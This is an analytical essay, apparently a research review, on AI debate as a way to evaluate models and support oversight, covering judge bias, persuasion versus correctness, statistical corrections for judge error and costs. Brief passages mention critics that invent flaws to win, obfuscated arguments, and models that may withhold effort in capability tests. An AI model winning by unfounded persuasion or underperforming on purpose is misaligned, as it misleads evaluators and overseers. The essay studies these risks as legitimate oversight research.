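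The format can explain this. Every defender receives the official answer, so a model gains nothing by having memorised it, and as challenger it has to argue against that answer. The test may still be vulnerable to leaked arguments, because Cao and Zhao plan to publish their debate logs, and a model trained on those logs could learn which arguments won on these 50 questions.

### Winning with the wrong answer

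When Mistral 7B defended the official answer against DeepSeek V3, it won only 10% of the time. Cao and Zhao cite this as evidence that debates reveal true competence. But if the official answers are right, the judge also sided with a wrong answer in 90% of those debates.

In debates against DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 8B won 22% of the time when defending the official answer and 12% when challenging it. DeepSeek V3 therefore won 88% of the time when defending the official answer and 78% when challenging it. Overall, the official answer won (22 + 88)/2, or 55%, of these debates, compared with 52% of the debates between the two versions of Llama.

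Winning in this tournament therefore depends far more on which model is arguing than on which side has the correct answer. GPT-4o, the main judge, chose the official answer to 72% of the same questions when it answered them alone and saw all the exam's options. The judging prompt may partly explain why correctness matters less, because it told the judge to ignore which answer was correct. A prompt that asked for the right answer might produce a different ranking, and comparing the two rankings would be a simple way to check.

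Winning with a wrong answer still takes ability, because the challenger has to know the subject well enough to invent a plausible alternative and find weak points in the defender's case. Cao and Zhao also expect rhetoric to matter less as questions get harder, because persuasion without substance stops working. The opposite seems at least as likely, since a judge can check less of the argument on a harder question.

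### How much persuasion depends on truth

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied persuasion on its own. Participants discussed a British policy proposal by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The AI models shifted opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

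The models' advantage seems to come from saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words, while the human debaters' averaged 54. After coaching, the debaters still trailed the models by 4.1 points, but the gap disappeared when the experimenters limited the models to human length and speed. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

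These conversations differ from debates because nobody argued the other side. An opponent can expose a false claim, which is the main reason to expect debate to do better than one-sided persuasion. Participants also gave opinions on policy instead of picking a correct answer. But Cao and Zhao's prompts set no word limit for debaters, and Khan and colleagues had already found that a model judge preferred longer arguments. Some wins may therefore reflect how much a model writes. Repeating part of the tournament with arguments of fixed length would show how many.

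The judge's role is clearer in debates on questions without a right answer. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* had nine models debate 25 open topics, with GPT-4 as the judge. Each pair debated every topic twice, swapping roles for the second debate, and a model had to win both to win the topic. The resulting ranking was close to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. Only three of the 36 pairs of models were in a different order.

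That agreement doesn't show whether the debates measure reasoning or persuasion, because people who vote on replies can also be swayed, as the paper acknowledges. When GPT-4 had to name the main reason for each verdict, it most often chose clarity or coherence. The paper also says that a weak judge may favour the model that sounds more factual over the one that is more factual. It argues that persuasiveness is what matters for everyday chatbot use, which is a reasonable defence of the ranking as a measure of conversation but not of accuracy.

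Many topics in that tournament had no winner. Llama-2-70b beat Llama-2-13b on seven of the 25 topics and lost none, leaving 18 undecided. This may be because the judge already favoured one side. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) studied questions on which people disagree, such as moral dilemmas and matters of taste, and found that model judges tended to keep their initial stance whichever models were debating. If a judge sticks with the side it favoured at the start, each debater wins once when they swap sides, and the topic is undecided. Swapping sides is fair to both models, but it can't show which one debated better if the judge had already made up its mind.

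### When several judges agree

Cao and Zhao also ran the same four-model tournament under seven different judges. Six of them produced the same ranking, with Mistral Large first, then GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8×7B and Mistral 7B. The seventh judge, Mistral 7B, repeatedly failed to give its verdict in the required format, so the system awarded the debates to the defender by default. Because the models swapped roles, each won between 149 and 151 of its 300 debates, so the judge's failure left them nearly tied instead of producing a false ranking.

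The other six agreed on the order of the four debaters, but most of that order was easy to get right because the debaters' accuracies were 70%, 62%, 38% and 34%. Mistral Large had only five more wins than GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.1 8B as judge, and two more with its fine-tuned version. The gap between the best and worst debaters was 147 wins with GPT-4o as judge but 40 with Llama 3.1 8B.

This narrowing matters for Cao and Zhao's claim that debates have no upper limit and could rank even superintelligent models. Weak judges can tell a good debater from a poor one, but they may not be able to rank two debaters who are both far more able than they are. The eleven models in the main tournament, now several generations old, scored between 34% and 80% on the questions, so the experiment didn't test whether debates can rank models that ordinary accuracy no longer separates.

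Judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. The six judges that agreed came from only three developers, and two were versions of the same Llama model. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) studied how frontier models judge debate systems that retrieve evidence, and found that the judges often agreed strongly, partly because they belonged to the same model family. Estimates of the judges' accuracy based on their consensus did not reliably match the official scores. The gap was largest on the maxim of quality, the conversational rule against saying anything false or unsupported. This criterion matters most for a test of reasoning.

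A better method is to check a judge against cases with a known answer. *RankJudge* (2026) generates pairs of conversations in which one is unambiguously worse, and scores judges on whether they identify it. The ratings of 21 frontier judges spanned nearly 1,200 Elo points, and the weaker judges were much better at spotting some kinds of failure than others. In a tournament, such a judge would favour debaters who make the kinds of mistake it misses. The conversations in *RankJudge* aren't debates, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a model judges debates well, but a tester could build similar pairs from debate transcripts.

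### Opponents who don't press hard enough

A win also depends on the opponent. In the master's dissertation *Social Reasoning in Machines*, Pecher (2026) concludes that debate alone doesn't put enough pressure on models to benchmark them accurately. In Pecher's format, which has no judge, several models answer a multiple-choice question, criticise each other's answers and may revise their own. Each model is scored on its accuracy after each round. Groups made up of copies of one model hardly changed. In mixed groups, the strongest model had no critic as good as itself, so each model faced a different test.

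Pecher's remedy is to have the same eight critics, of various sizes and from several developers, challenge every model. On 100 questions about common misconceptions, Gemma 3 4B rose from 50.7% to 78.3% after three rounds, while the much larger Gemma 3 27B rose only from 72.3% to 74.0%. Pecher infers that the larger model can't reliably correct itself and that ordinary benchmarks don't show this.

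The evidence for that inference is weak. Each score is an average of three runs, Pecher did no significance tests, and the final gap between the two Gemma models is small enough to be due to chance. Some critics were also far stronger than the models they criticised. Gemma 3 4B may have improved by adopting their answers, in which case its score partly measures how readily it accepts advice. Accepting advice can also cause errors. In another of Pecher's experiments, one model a few times gradually convinced the whole group that a participant from a different developer was a copy of itself, even though the transcript showed otherwise.

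Weak opponents are a problem in ordinary tournaments too. DeepSeek V3's 759 wins show that its arguments were more convincing than those of ten other models, but no expert took part, so we can't tell whether its arguments would survive expert objections. A fixed panel of strong critics would make scores easier to compare over time, as long as the critics' errors don't decide the result.

### What a win rate can stand for

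A high win rate is reasonable evidence that a model can build a case, answer objections and find weaknesses in an opponent's position well enough to convince a particular kind of judge. When the gaps between models are large and judges from different developers agree, the ranking probably reflects real differences in debating skill. Such a ranking is useful to someone choosing debaters for a later test or worried about how persuasive a model is.

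Winning debates is poor evidence that a model knows the answers, because the experimenter supplies them half the time. It also doesn't show how well a model judges its own uncertainty, or whether the model would find the right answer without an opponent. The correlation of 0.89 means that among these eleven models, the better debaters usually answered more questions correctly. A new model could break that pattern if its developer had trained it specifically to persuade.

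A low win rate can also come from honesty. Suppose a model always wins when it defends the official answer and always concedes when told to attack it. It would win 50% of its debates and finish below GPT-4o mini, which won 56%. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found a milder form of this effect, with models arguing more persuasively for positions that matched their beliefs. A model that knows the official answer is right may therefore challenge it less effectively than one that doesn't know.

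Preparation affects the score as well. Hugging Face's *Letting Large Models Debate* (2024) describes FlagEval Debate, a contest in four languages organised by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Early on, one model wrote speeches for both sides and others agreed with their opponents when they shouldn't have. The organisers fixed such problems by changing the prompts and input format, and expected models to improve significantly with further tuning. Developers tuned five of the 13 entrants themselves and the organisers set up the other eight, so a gap between two entrants could partly reflect who prepared them. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) tests a team of four agents that search, analyse, write and review, so the team's rating can't be credited to the underlying model alone.

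More detailed scoring would make these explanations easier to separate. FlagEval Debate combines audience votes with reviews by debate experts, because votes alone can reward style. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model debate 20 experienced human debaters, and five people rated each of the 100 debates on 11 dimensions as well as choosing a winner. A tournament with an answer key can more simply publish two win rates for each model, one for arguing for the official answer and one for arguing against it. DeepSeek V3 beat Llama 3.1 8B 88% of the time when arguing for the official answer and 78% when arguing against it, so 10 points of the result depended on having the right answer.

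## What does a debate cost the judge?

Training needs far more verdicts than testing does. A training run that scores 64 solutions at each of 1,000 steps would need 64,000 verdicts. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study took roughly nine minutes per verdict, and at that rate the run would take 9,600 hours of judging. The judge in training therefore has to be a fast model. Michael and colleagues suggest training a model judge on verdicts from skilled people and using its verdicts to reward the debaters, while people keep checking it on new subjects. In the slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman also considers language models a good stand-in for people during training.

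People can judge the debates in a test because a test can work with hundreds of verdicts, or with a single debate if the question is whether one answer is right. Human verdicts are still harder to get than verdicts from models. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models.

### How many verdicts are enough

The number of verdicts a tester needs to measure a debate's accuracy depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If accuracy is near 80%, about 246 verdicts fix it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Showing that one protocol is better than another takes many more:

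```
One accuracy p, to within m:
n = 1.96² · p(1 - p) / m²
  = 3.84 · 0.16 / 0.05²  ≈ 246

Telling p1 from p2 (per protocol):
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p1(1 - p1) + p2(1 - p2)] / (p1 - p2)²
  = 7.84 · (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05²  ≈ 1,090
```

The second calculation compares accuracies of 80% and 75%. It uses the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, so the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

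Larger differences take fewer verdicts to detect, but still more than most studies with human judges have collected. With human debaters, Michael and colleagues found that judges were 84% accurate in debate and 74% accurate in consultancy. Detecting that gap takes about 256 verdicts per protocol, and they had 154 debates and 96 consultancies. If the true gap is 10 points, an experiment of that size would reach significance only about half the time.

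A tester needs fewer verdicts if both protocols are run on the same questions. Suppose only debate gives the right verdict on 10% of the questions, only consultancy does on 5%, and the two agree on the rest. About 470 questions are then enough to detect the 5-point difference, which takes 940 verdicts instead of 2,180. With human judges, different people have to judge the two versions of each question, because anyone who has read one already knows much of the other.

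The formulas also assume that verdicts are independent, which they aren't if a few people give most of them. Michael and colleagues' judges varied a lot in skill, and the best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged. If each person judges 47 debates, as in Khan and colleagues' final test, even a correlation of 0.02 between one person's verdicts multiplies the required number by 1 + 46 × 0.02, or 1.92. The tester then needs about 470 verdicts instead of 246. Carro and colleagues avoided repeated verdicts from the same person by showing each participant only one debate or consultancy, but that requires many more participants. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses after excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly and dropping some others to balance the groups. At that rate, 246 usable verdicts would take about 335 recruits.

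### The fewest bits a judge must read

The judge may not have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of deciding correctly. This measure doesn't include how much the debaters write.

The main method is cross-examination, in which a debater points to one error in a written-out computation rather than questioning a saved copy of the opponent. For example, the debate might be about a question that a circuit can answer with 0 or 1. A circuit is a fixed network of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

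Alice claims that the answer is 0, and Bob claims that it is 1. The debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob names one gate where Alice's output doesn't follow from the two inputs, or points out that her final output is 1.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, looks up its output and two inputs, and checks that gate alone.

Suppose the circuit computes (a AND b) OR c, with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. The right answer is 1, but Alice claims it is 0. If she writes 1 for the AND gate, her final 0 is wrong, because 1 OR 0 is 1. If she writes 0 for the AND gate, that gate is wrong. Bob can point to an error either way. The same holds for a circuit of any size, since a computation in which every gate is right must end in the right answer. If the answer is 0, Alice can write the true values, and there is no error for Bob to point to.

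Naming one gate among s takes log2(s) bits, and the gate's output and inputs take three more. The judge therefore has to read at most

```
log2(s) + 3 bits
```

For a circuit with a million gates, that is 20 + 3 = 23 bits. A trillion gates would take 43.

The debaters can treat the judge's work the same way. If the judge would need a long calculation to decide a debate, Alice writes that calculation out and Bob points to an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that for every problem in PSPACE, the large class from the 2018 theorem, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

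The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads ten bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can look in at most 1,023 places across all possible debates. An answer that depends on more than 1,023 bits of the question can't be settled in ten reads, because some of those bits would never affect the verdict. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most about three bits. For a million-bit question, 20 reads is closer to the minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that around 20 is enough however complex the problem is, but their upper bound rises slowly with the size of the circuit.

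These numbers don't translate into a judge's working time. Three letters of ordinary computer text take 24 bits, and nobody can judge an argument from three letters. The theorem applies to steps that are plainly right or wrong, and few steps in an argument about a short story are. The proof also assumes that Bob always finds the bad gate, but real debaters sometimes can't, as with obfuscated arguments. For a million gates, Alice has to write a million values and Bob has to check them.

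The judge must also read without error. If a judge misreads 1% of bits, the chance of at least one mistake in 23 reads is 1 − 0.99^23, or about 21%. If even one bit of the gate's number is wrong, the judge looks in the wrong place. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between actual language models show the same logarithmic scaling.

### What judging has taken in practice

Khan and colleagues capped their transcripts at 900 words over three rounds. Their judges spent over a thousand hours giving verdicts. If those hours cover all 6,476 human judgments in the study, each one took a little over nine minutes. Reading 900 words at 250 words a minute takes about four minutes, so more than half the time went to other tasks, such as weighing the arguments, writing explanations and, in some conditions, questioning the debaters.

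At nine minutes per verdict, a test that needs 246 verdicts takes about 37 hours of judging, and a comparison that needs 2,180 takes about 330. Carro and colleagues paid participants in their basic debate condition an average of £16.93 an hour. At that rate, the smaller test would cost roughly £625 in judges' pay.

Preparation adds a great deal to this. Only 953 of Khan and colleagues' judgments came from the final test. The others came from earlier phases, which included training the judges and five weeks of refining the procedure. The researchers kept 21 of the 30 people they had recruited. The thousand hours come to more than an hour for each judgment in the final test. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to get from their first pilots to their final results.

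Judging one debate can also disqualify a person from judging others on the same material. A hidden-story debate works only if the judge doesn't know the story, so Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question per story. A tester with a few trusted judges and a narrow subject may run out of questions those judges can still judge before running out of money.

Michael and colleagues report that their debates were 68% as long as their consultancies, measured in rounds, with an average of 2.7 rounds in a debate and 4.0 in a consultancy. Each debate round contained more text, about 1,319 characters against 1,004. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy, so the judge read about 89% as much in a debate. The difference in quotation was larger, as debates quoted 61% as much of the story.

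Their judges could end a session whenever they liked, and a scoring rule charged them for each extra round:

```
score = log2(probability given to the right answer)
        - 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)
```

Raising the probability of the right answer from 80% to 83% roughly offsets the scoring penalty for one round. Debates between people added more than the penalty, at an average of 0.09 bits per round. Consultancies, and debates between copies of GPT-4, added 0.01 or less. In those formats, the average judge would have scored higher by giving both answers equal probability and stopping at the start.

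The scores were low even though the verdicts were right at least 74% of the time, because the scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who is right 78% of the time but always claims 95% certainty scores −1.01, even without the penalty for rounds. The same judge would score −0.76 by claiming 78% certainty, and −1 by always declaring a toss-up. This matters only to a tester who relies on the judge's stated confidence as well as the verdict.

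### Dropping the rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues tested how much of a debate the judge needs to see. In their full proposer-critic format, two rounds of speeches follow the critic's opening assessment. In the short version, the judge sees only the answer and that assessment. In the three pairings where debate helped, the two versions led to the same verdict on 94% to 99% of the problems. Macro-F1, their measure of how well the judge sorts right answers from wrong ones, did not differ significantly between them.

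The table gives macro-F1 for one of those pairings, on programming problems. The larger judge is the same size as the debaters.

| What the judge reads | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| The answer and the proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The answer and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| The full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

One independent critique therefore gave essentially all of the gain here. The evidence is weaker for the two puzzle pairings, because a small loss would be hard to detect with only 120 puzzles.

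Shortening the debate may do some harm when the judge is weak. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked the answer even less often in the short version. For the gpt-oss judge, the share of correct verdicts that involved a check fell from 31% to 16%. Macro-F1 didn't fall, but a judge that merely repeats the critic offers no protection against a bad critic.

The tester can probably drop the judge's questions too. Khan and colleagues found identical accuracy whether or not human judges could question the debaters between rounds. Without questions, the tester can prepare all the transcripts in advance, and judges can read them at any time.

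Removing the opponent saves the judge more reading but is riskier. In Carro and colleagues' study, people's average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after consultancies, in which a model argues without an opponent, while their accuracy fell slightly. After debates, confidence rose less, from 58% to 68%, and accuracy also rose.

### When another round is worth reading

One critique was enough for Elasky and colleagues partly because their critics were honest. When these critics erred, they usually accepted a bad answer rather than inventing a flaw in a good one, so the proposer had little to rebut. Critics that learn to win by any means do invent flaws, as the 2026 training runs showed, so a proposer with a correct answer needs a chance to reply. A reply also matters more when the judge can't test the objection directly. On a programming problem, the judge can work through the critic's example,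 but to check a claim about a long document, the judge may need an opponent who has read it.

Extra rounds are useful only if the debaters answer each other. Khan and colleagues, and later Arnesen and colleagues, found that extra rounds didn't help in debates between models about stories hidden from the judge. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges rated human debaters 2.5 out of 5 for engaging with their opponents' arguments, and GPT-4 1.6. Stopping early seems to have hurt accuracy in those debates, since in 25% of the wrong verdicts the judge had decided after a single round. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring a second round, and another whenever the judge changes sides.

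The possibility of another round can also be useful, even if that round never takes place. Debaters who know they are on their final turn can make a false claim knowing that their opponent can't reply. Michael and colleagues therefore recommend that debaters always argue as though another turn might follow. A tester could tell debaters that the debate may continue, show the judge two rounds, and add more only if the judge is still unsure.

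In theory, more rounds can also replace a very long first statement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a second way to debate a circuit, starting at the final gate and working backwards. Alice still claims that the output is 0. If the final gate is an AND gate, her claim requires at least one of its inputs to be 0, so she points to one. If that input comes from an OR gate, Bob, who thinks the gate outputs 1, points to one of its inputs that he says is 1. They take turns until they reach a bit of the original question, which the judge looks up. A circuit with a million gates can have only 20 layers. The debate then takes 20 short moves, and the judge reads 21 bits. Neither player has to write out a million values, but both must know which input to point to at every gate.

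### Other ways to check an answer

The most obvious alternative to a debate is to have the judge read the source material. The stories in the reading experiments are 5,000 to 8,000 words long, according to Michael, so they take 20 to 32 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A debate of about 1,000 words takes four minutes. But Michael and colleagues estimate that accuracy on their questions could reach 92.5%, compared with 84% after a debate. Someone who has read a story can also answer many questions about it. With five questions per story, half an hour of reading comes to six minutes per question, which is less than a debate verdict took in Khan and colleagues' study.

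Debate has a clearer advantage when the material is much longer. Reading 500,000 words of records would take about 33 hours. The debate transcript might still be around 1,000 words if the debaters could find the decisive passages, since Michael and colleagues' human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Khan and colleagues say it is an open question how well their approach works with that much evidence.

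Sometimes more reading doesn't help because the judge lacks the expertise. Bowman describes GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, as hard for scientists from other fields even with web access and tens of minutes per question. Someone in the right subfield can answer them. An expert's time costs more than a layperson's, but debates have helped little when the judge lacks skill rather than access to a text, so the expert is probably the better choice when one is available.

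A formal proof, where one is possible, is better than a debate. A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, verifies every step, so the judge only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question. The work falls on whoever writes the proof, and most questions can't be stated precisely enough to have one. Automatic tests can check programs in a similar way, but the tests can contain mistakes. Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and found cases where the tests didn't match the written task, which they used to correct the benchmark. Debate can therefore help to check automatic tests as well as replace them.

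Adding judges is simple but takes a lot of people's time. With 246 verdicts, having three people vote on each question leaves only 82 questions, and the margin of error on an accuracy of 80% grows from 5 points to almost 9. To measure a protocol, it is usually better to use the verdicts on more questions. Having several judges vote makes more sense when a lot depends on one answer. Discussion takes even more time, since four people talking for ten minutes use 40 minutes of judges' time, and it didn't improve accuracy in Carro and colleagues' human groups.

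The cheapest option may be to use a stronger model as the judge. In the table above, the smaller judge scored 0.661, while the larger judge scored 0.801 from the answer alone. A critique added another 4.6 points for the larger judge, bringing it to 0.846. A tester who can run the large model as a critic can also use it as the judge, so the main reason to keep the smaller judge is that the tester trusts it more.

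Models can also replace human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gave model judges the personas of human judges, and they were more accurate than both the humans and ordinary model judges. After a debate, they were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Such judges are attractive when only accuracy matters, but a test of whether people can be misled still needs human judges.

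### What the debaters spend

The debaters' computation is separate from the judge's reading and can grow without adding to it. In Khan and colleagues' main debates, the judge read at most 900 words, but the two debaters each wrote 16 drafts of every argument over three rounds, or 96 drafts per debate. Each draft required a model to process a story of about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), so the debaters' input came to at least 670,000 tokens. A system that stores the processed story can avoid repeating much of that work.

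Spending more on the debaters makes sense if it saves a person's time or prevents mistakes. At Carro and colleagues' rate for debates, nine minutes of a judge's time costs about £2.50, and a tester can compare the computing bill with that figure.

When the judge is a model, its reading is only a small part of the total work. A full debate in Elasky and colleagues' format takes about seven model outputs: the answer, the critic's opening assessment, four speeches and the verdict. The short version takes three. Khan and colleagues had their model judges read each debate twice, with the debaters in opposite orders, to cancel out a preference for one position. Doing the same here would add another verdict to either version.

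## When is a verdict evidence that a model has a capability?

When a judge reads a debate about a model's answer to an open question and accepts the answer, the tester might conclude that the answer is right. After many such debates, the tester might conclude that the model solves questions of this kind at a certain rate or, if the judge rejects nearly every answer, that it can't solve them. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

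The tester can use a verdict to judge whether one answer is right only if they know how likely the answer was to be right before the debate, and how often this judge accepts right and wrong answers. To estimate how often the model solves such questions, the tester also needs a fair sample of them, with the failures counted. To claim that the model can't solve them, the tester needs all of this and some reason to think that the model did its best and that the judge would have recognised a success.

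### How likely an accepted answer is to be right

Take a model that gets 30% of some set of questions right, and a judge with a true acceptance rate of 85% and a false acceptance rate of 25%. Of 1,000 answers, 300 are right, and the judge accepts 255 of those. The judge also accepts 175 of the 700 wrong answers. That makes 430 accepted answers, of which 255, or 59%, are right. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

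```
P(right | accepted) = r·t / (r·t + (1 - r)·f)
                    = 0.30·0.85 / (0.30·0.85 + 0.70·0.25)
                    ≈ 0.59

r = share of answers that are right, before any debate
t = true acceptance rate      f = false acceptance rate
```

If the false acceptance rate falls from 25% to 10%, the figure rises from 59% to 78%. Raising the true acceptance rate helps much less. A judge who accepted every right answer but still accepted 25% of the wrong ones would only reach 63%. To reach 95%, a judge who accepts 85% of right answers would have to accept fewer than 2% of wrong ones. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings cut false acceptances, the error that matters most here, by up to 10 points. A cut from 25% to 15% would raise the figure to 71%.

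The starting share matters just as much. If the model gets only 3% of such questions right, an accepted answer has less than a 10% chance of being right, even with the same judge. A tester can estimate this share from the model's record on similar questions, but there may be no such record for a famous open problem. In that case, it is better to report results for several starting shares than to pick one.

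### Correcting a solving rate

Now suppose the tester wants to know the model's solving rate and has only the verdicts. The judge accepted 172 of 400 answers, or 43%. This isn't the solving rate, because the accepted answers include wrong ones and the rejected answers include right ones. If θ is the true solving rate, the judge accepts a share p = θt + (1 − θ)f of all answers. Rearranging gives:

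```
θ = (p - f) / (t - f)
  = (0.43 - 0.25) / (0.85 - 0.25)
  = 0.30
```

The correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that mark other models' answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out its statistical behaviour in large samples.

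The raw acceptance rate can be too low as well as too high. In the example, it is too high when the model's true solving rate is below 62.5% and too low when the true rate is above that, because a stronger model produces more right answers that the judge might reject and fewer wrong ones that it might accept.

The tester also has to estimate t and f, using a calibration set of answers already known to be right or wrong. Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainty from the test and from the calibration set:

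```
Var(θ) ≈ [ p(1-p)/n + (1-θ)²·f(1-f)/m0 + θ²·t(1-t)/m1 ] / (t-f)²

n  = answers in the test
m0 = wrong answers in the calibration set
m1 = right answers in the calibration set
```

With 400 test answers and a calibration set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval around 30% runs from about 17% to 43%. A tester who treated the verdicts as correct would report 43%, with a narrower interval of 38% to 48% that excludes the true rate. Even an unlimited number of debates would leave a margin of about 10 points on either side. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty about the false acceptance rate, so the calibration set should contain more wrong answers than right ones.

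Experts who checked 200 of the model's answers directly would get a margin of about 6 points without any debates. Lee and colleagues found something similar on votes from Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven model judges they examined was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to be more precise than the same number of human labels. One judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The correction is therefore most useful when the tester can use one calibration set for many tests, or when nobody can label the test answers.

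It also needs a fairly good judge. The width of the interval depends on 1/(t − f), so halving the difference between the two acceptance rates at least roughly doubles the interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this difference for judges marking the answers of two small models. On mathematics questions, the difference for Mistral Large was 0.40 with one model's answers and 0.52 with the other's. On biology questions, it was 0.38 with one and 0.09 with the other, and in the latter case the true difference could easily be zero.

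The same judge can thus be useful for one model and nearly useless for another. Fiedler shows how this can mislead a tester who measures the judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuses them for a second model. One such comparison ranked the weaker model higher, with high apparent confidence. A tester comparing two models should calibrate the judge on each.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) contains a worked example of the correction. GPT-5.4 had to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The correction assumes that these rates hold for all 65,704 pairs, which the study lists as a limitation. To calculate the intervals, the study repeatedly resampled whole papers instead of single pairs, since pairs from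 the same paper are likely to resemble each other. A tester should likewise resample debates about the same story or theorem as a group.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

One confirmed success shows that a model can solve a problem of that kind, at least sometimes and under those conditions. But a judge's acceptance doesn't confirm a success, because the judge in the example would accept about five of every 20 answers even from a model that never solved anything. The 59% from Bayes' rule doesn't show that the model has the capability either, because the calculation assumes that the model gets 30% of such questions right. The tester needs to check at least a few of the accepted answers with a method that almost never accepts a wrong one, such as expert review or a formal proof. Debate can help choose which answers to check.

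A success may also be partly the work of people who helped the model. First Proof is a set of ten unpublished research problems that 11 mathematicians assembled to test AI systems. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI's models worked on the problems alongside human experts in February 2026, and the company's chief scientist conceded that the method left a lot to be desired. A correct proof produced that way is evidence about the model and the experts together.

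Failures are harder to interpret because they have more possible causes. The prompt may be poor, or the tester may have drawn too few answers. Even if an attempt succeeds, a weak critic may raise a false objection or a confused judge may reject the answer.

A debate test is especially bad at showing that a model's solving rate is close to zero. Suppose a model gets all 50 questions wrong. The judge will still accept 12 or 13 of its answers. The corrected rate will be about zero, but with the calibration set from the example, the tester can't rule out with 95% confidence a true rate as high as 21%. With a check that never accepted a wrong answer, 50 failures would lower that limit to about 6%.

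Even the lower limit describes only the model as the tester prompted it. The model might solve more problems with better elicitation, and it might have been withholding effort. This matters most when someone wants to call a model safe because it lacks a dangerous skill. Such a test can show, at most, that the model gave no sign of the skill after a stated amount of effort to elicit it.

### Known answers and unknown ones

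All these calculations take acceptance rates from questions with known answers and apply them to questions whose answers nobody knows. This is the weakest step in using debate to test a capability.

Lee and colleagues show that the corrected estimate remains sound if the new questions are harder only in that the model gets more of them wrong, because t and f stay the same. The correction fails if the judge also finds it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones.

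Suppose the model solves 10% of the new questions, and the judge accepts 75% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The judge will then accept 43.5% of all answers, almost the same share as before, so a tester can't detect the change from the verdicts alone. A tester who uses the old acceptance rates will report a solving rate of 31%, about three times the true rate. They will also think an accepted answer has a 60% chance of being right, when the chance is 17%.

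Elasky and colleagues cite two findings that give reason to expect the rates to change. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared ways of overseeing AI systems in four games and found that all of them, including debate, worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. It's hard to predict which effect will dominate on a new set of questions.

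Copies of the same model may share more mistakes on research questions than on exam questions. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of wrong answers when the critic shares the proposer's mistake, and 10% when it doesn't. If the critic shares 20% of the proposer's mistakes on exam questions, the judge accepts 24% of wrong answers overall. If it shares half of them on research questions, the judge accepts 45%.

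Obfuscated arguments, where neither debater can locate the error, are also more likely on harder questions because the arguments are longer. A calibration set may consist of one-page solutions, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a 1,147-page AI-written proof about Yang–Mills theory. If a critic finds no error in a proof that long, the tester can't use the critic's record on one-page solutions to estimate the chance that it missed one.

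A judge's prior beliefs may also be less helpful on open questions than on settled ones, where an educated judge's first guess is often right because the answer is in the textbooks. For example, in October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the limits of algorithms that most experts had assumed was true. A judge who shared that assumption would start out sceptical of the disproof whether or not it was correct.

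Correcting a judge on one question may not help much with another. Carro and colleagues had some participants read a debate about one claim and then answer a question about a different claim on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but the change was not statistically significant.

### Partial remedies

The tester can make the calibration set more like the questions of interest, for example by planting errors in correct proofs from the same field, as in the test for critics. The tester then counts how many of the faulty proofs the judge accepts. This will probably underestimate the false acceptance rate, because a model's own mistakes tend to be harder to spot than planted ones.

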